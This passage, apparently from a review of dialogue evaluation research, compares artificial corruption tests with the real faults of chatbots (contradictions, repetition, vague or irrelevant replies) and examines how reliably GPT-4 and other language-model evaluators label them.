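Irrelevant replies had been the most common fault but no longer appeared, while contradictions and repetition were about as common as before. With only 100 conversations, the true rate behind the 14% could easily be 9% or 22%. Broken language was already rare in the older chatbots, although the 1% counts only replies that were impossible to interpret. So by the time Khalid and Lee published their suite in 2022, pronoun swaps that produce "they is" tested for an error that good chatbots rarely made.

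The drop in irrelevant replies may be partly due to how GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations. It produced both speakers' turns in one go, so it never had to answer an unexpected remark, whereas the older chatbots were talking to people.

The remaining faults are fluent and on topic. In one conversation, Yasmine worries that she won't find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then says that her current job doesn't pay that well. In another, a hair stylist suggests starting with a short cut, since they can always go longer if the client changes her mind. A negation rule might produce an error like Yasmine's, but none of the corruptions in the earlier suites is designed to produce one like the stylist's.

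Mendonça and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 122,648 replies from 10,000 SODA conversations, and it labelled 74.6% as faultless. The most common faults were incoherence (6.93%) and lack of engagement (6.50%), which mostly meant vague replies such as "ok" or "sure". The team had picked the longest conversations because they expected more contradictions there, so these fault rates may be too high for SODA as a whole.

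### What GPT-4's labels are worth

Three people checked each of 200 labelled replies and on average accepted 86% of GPT-4's verdicts. A majority accepted 77% of the verdicts for incoherence, 73% for lack of common sense and 61% for repetition.

The figure for repetition comes from only 18 replies, and the instructions may have confused the annotators. The guidelines printed with the paper give the definition of repetition under fluency and the definition of an unsupported assumption under repetition. The annotators also had examples of each fault, so they may have worked out what was meant, but some of the labels they rejected could have been correct.

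GPT-4 also missed faults. A majority disagreed with about five of its 61 "no fault" labels. If that rate held for the whole collection, GPT-4 would have missed a fault in about 6% of all replies, nearly as many as it marked as incoherent.

Nobody checked the labels for lack of engagement, because the guidelines treated this fault as subjective. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that people might find some of these replies acceptable, since language models tend to prefer long, helpful answers. The 6.50% is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-3.5 was too vague.

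The checkers also saw GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, which could have swayed them. In a second experiment, five people rated 100 replies, then saw GPT-4's list of faults and could change their ratings. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82, mostly because they lowered their scores. They may have recognized real faults they had overlooked, or accepted a few that weren't real.

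GPT-4's labels have the clearest effect when other models train on them. The table gives Spearman correlations with GPT-4's ratings of SODA replies and with human ratings of replies in FED, an older collection.

| Evaluator | GPT-4's ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3-mini, trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.59 | 0.49 |
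| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Training nearly doubled Phi-3-mini's correlation with GPT-4's ratings on Soda-Eval but raised its correlation with human ratings on FED by only 0.04. Llama's correlation with the FED ratings fell. Both models' correlations with human ratings of Topical-Chat replies rose slightly. Some of the gap between the Soda-Eval and FED results may arise because FED's replies come from older chatbots that made different mistakes. But a model can also do well on Soda-Eval by learning GPT-4's rating habits, including its tendency to penalize "ok".

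Without that training, the evaluators gave a fluent explanation that named every fault for only 27% to 36% of faulty replies, or 62% to 68% when lack of engagement was excluded. They were mostly good at spotting bad grammar, a fault that had nearly disappeared, but often missed contradictions and lapses of common sense.

### Newer chatbots and rare faults

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues used one language model to play a user with a given situation, mood and personality, and a separate model to reply. The replying model was one of eight open chatbots with 3 to 72 billion parameters. After the team removed faulty conversations, including those in which the simulated user started acting as the chatbot, 35,927 remained.

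GPT-4.1 gave the top overall rating to more than 80% of the conversations in every language except German, where it was 70%. Outside German, it found irrelevant replies, lack of empathy and lack of common sense each in fewer than 5% of conversations. Even the most accurate chatbot gave false information in 2.7% of conversations. Some broken language remained. The Qwen chatbots often mixed Chinese or English words into their German, which a test with jumbled English words would imitate poorly.

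The human annotators' comments on the smaller set of 600 conversations show the faults more clearly. One French user had spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggested scooping it out with a spatula or a bread knife. A German chatbot recommended a weather app that no longer exists and told the user several times that they had earned a shower and some sleep.

LLM evaluators' scores correlated only moderately with the annotators' overall ratings. OpenAI's o3 had the highest Spearman correlation (0.48), GPT-5 reached 0.46 and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest (0.28). On single faults, the evaluators' accuracy was often above 85%, but the best F1 scores for empathy and common sense were below 0.4. Accuracy can be high when F1 is low because most conversations don't have the fault. If 5 conversations in 100 lack empathy, an evaluator that never reports the fault misses all five but is still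 95% accurate.

Corruption tests can overstate how reliable an evaluator's flags are, because half the replies in them are usually bad. Suppose an evaluator flags 80% of contradictions but also 10% of good replies. In a test with equal numbers of each, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 7% of replies contain a contradiction, about the rate of incoherence in GPT-4's labels, just 38% are correct, so a developer using the evaluator to find faults in real conversations would mostly be reading good replies.

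### How real repetition and contradiction differ

Repetition still occurs, but the German chatbot repeated an idea in new words, while the artificial versions repeat a phrase or a whole turn exactly. A metric could catch every exact repetition, such as "bad allergies bad allergies", and still miss the chatbot's second and third mentions of the shower.

GPT-4.1 also repeats itself when it plays the user. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* compared its turns with people's and found too much repetition and redundant information, but almost none of eight other behaviours, including contradictions and misunderstandings. The contradiction count is less certain than the repetition count, because the study's LLM judges agreed poorly with people about contradictions.

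The best evidence on real contradictions comes from *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024), which gave eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, 4,350 conversations that ended with a follow-up question about something the chatbot's side had said earlier. Three people judged each reply, and at least two found a contradiction in 10,503 replies, about 30%. The questions were chosen to provoke contradictions, so the rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower.

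Sato and colleagues then compared these with DECODE, the human-written contradictions that Zhang and colleagues used in their tests of whole dialogues. Chatbots sometimes contradicted themselves within a single reply. One said "I've been to this place before" and then said the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 4 of 50 sampled contradictions were of this kind, compared with none of 200 from DECODE.

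Annotators also agreed less often about the chatbots' contradictions. When one annotator saw a contradiction in a human-written reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with only 30.4% for the chatbots' replies. In one case, a speaker who has just had an interview thinks it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview." This is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. A test built from clear, deliberate contradictions leaves out many such cases, so it probably overstates how well a metric would do in use.

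Some crude corruptions resemble errors that real chatbots make. Khalid and Lee made a speaker repeat the other person's answer, which looked artificial, but one of Sato and colleagues' chatbots made a similar mistake. Speaking for someone who had spent the weekend photographing snow, it said it had enjoyed the cold rain, a detail that belonged to the other speaker.

To create subtler contradictions, Tang and colleagues told a language model to use different wording from the earlier claim. This makes the test harder but not always more realistic, since the chatbot in the example about the unvisited country contradicted itself quite openly.

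The source of the errors matters in training too. Sato and colleagues trained a detector on human-written contradictions, but it had limited accuracy on contradictions produced by chatbots. Training on the chatbots' contradictions improved its accuracy. In mathematics, by contrast, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that LLM evaluators have much more trouble with solutions by real students than with those written by language models.

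A tester could combine real errors with the control of a corruption test by repairing a chatbot's faulty reply. Yasmine's reply, for example, needs only one change, so that her current job is secure *and* pays well. A sound metric should score the repaired version higher, and people could rate both to show by how much. The tester would need to collect new errors as chatbots changed, but wouldn't have to guess which errors they make.
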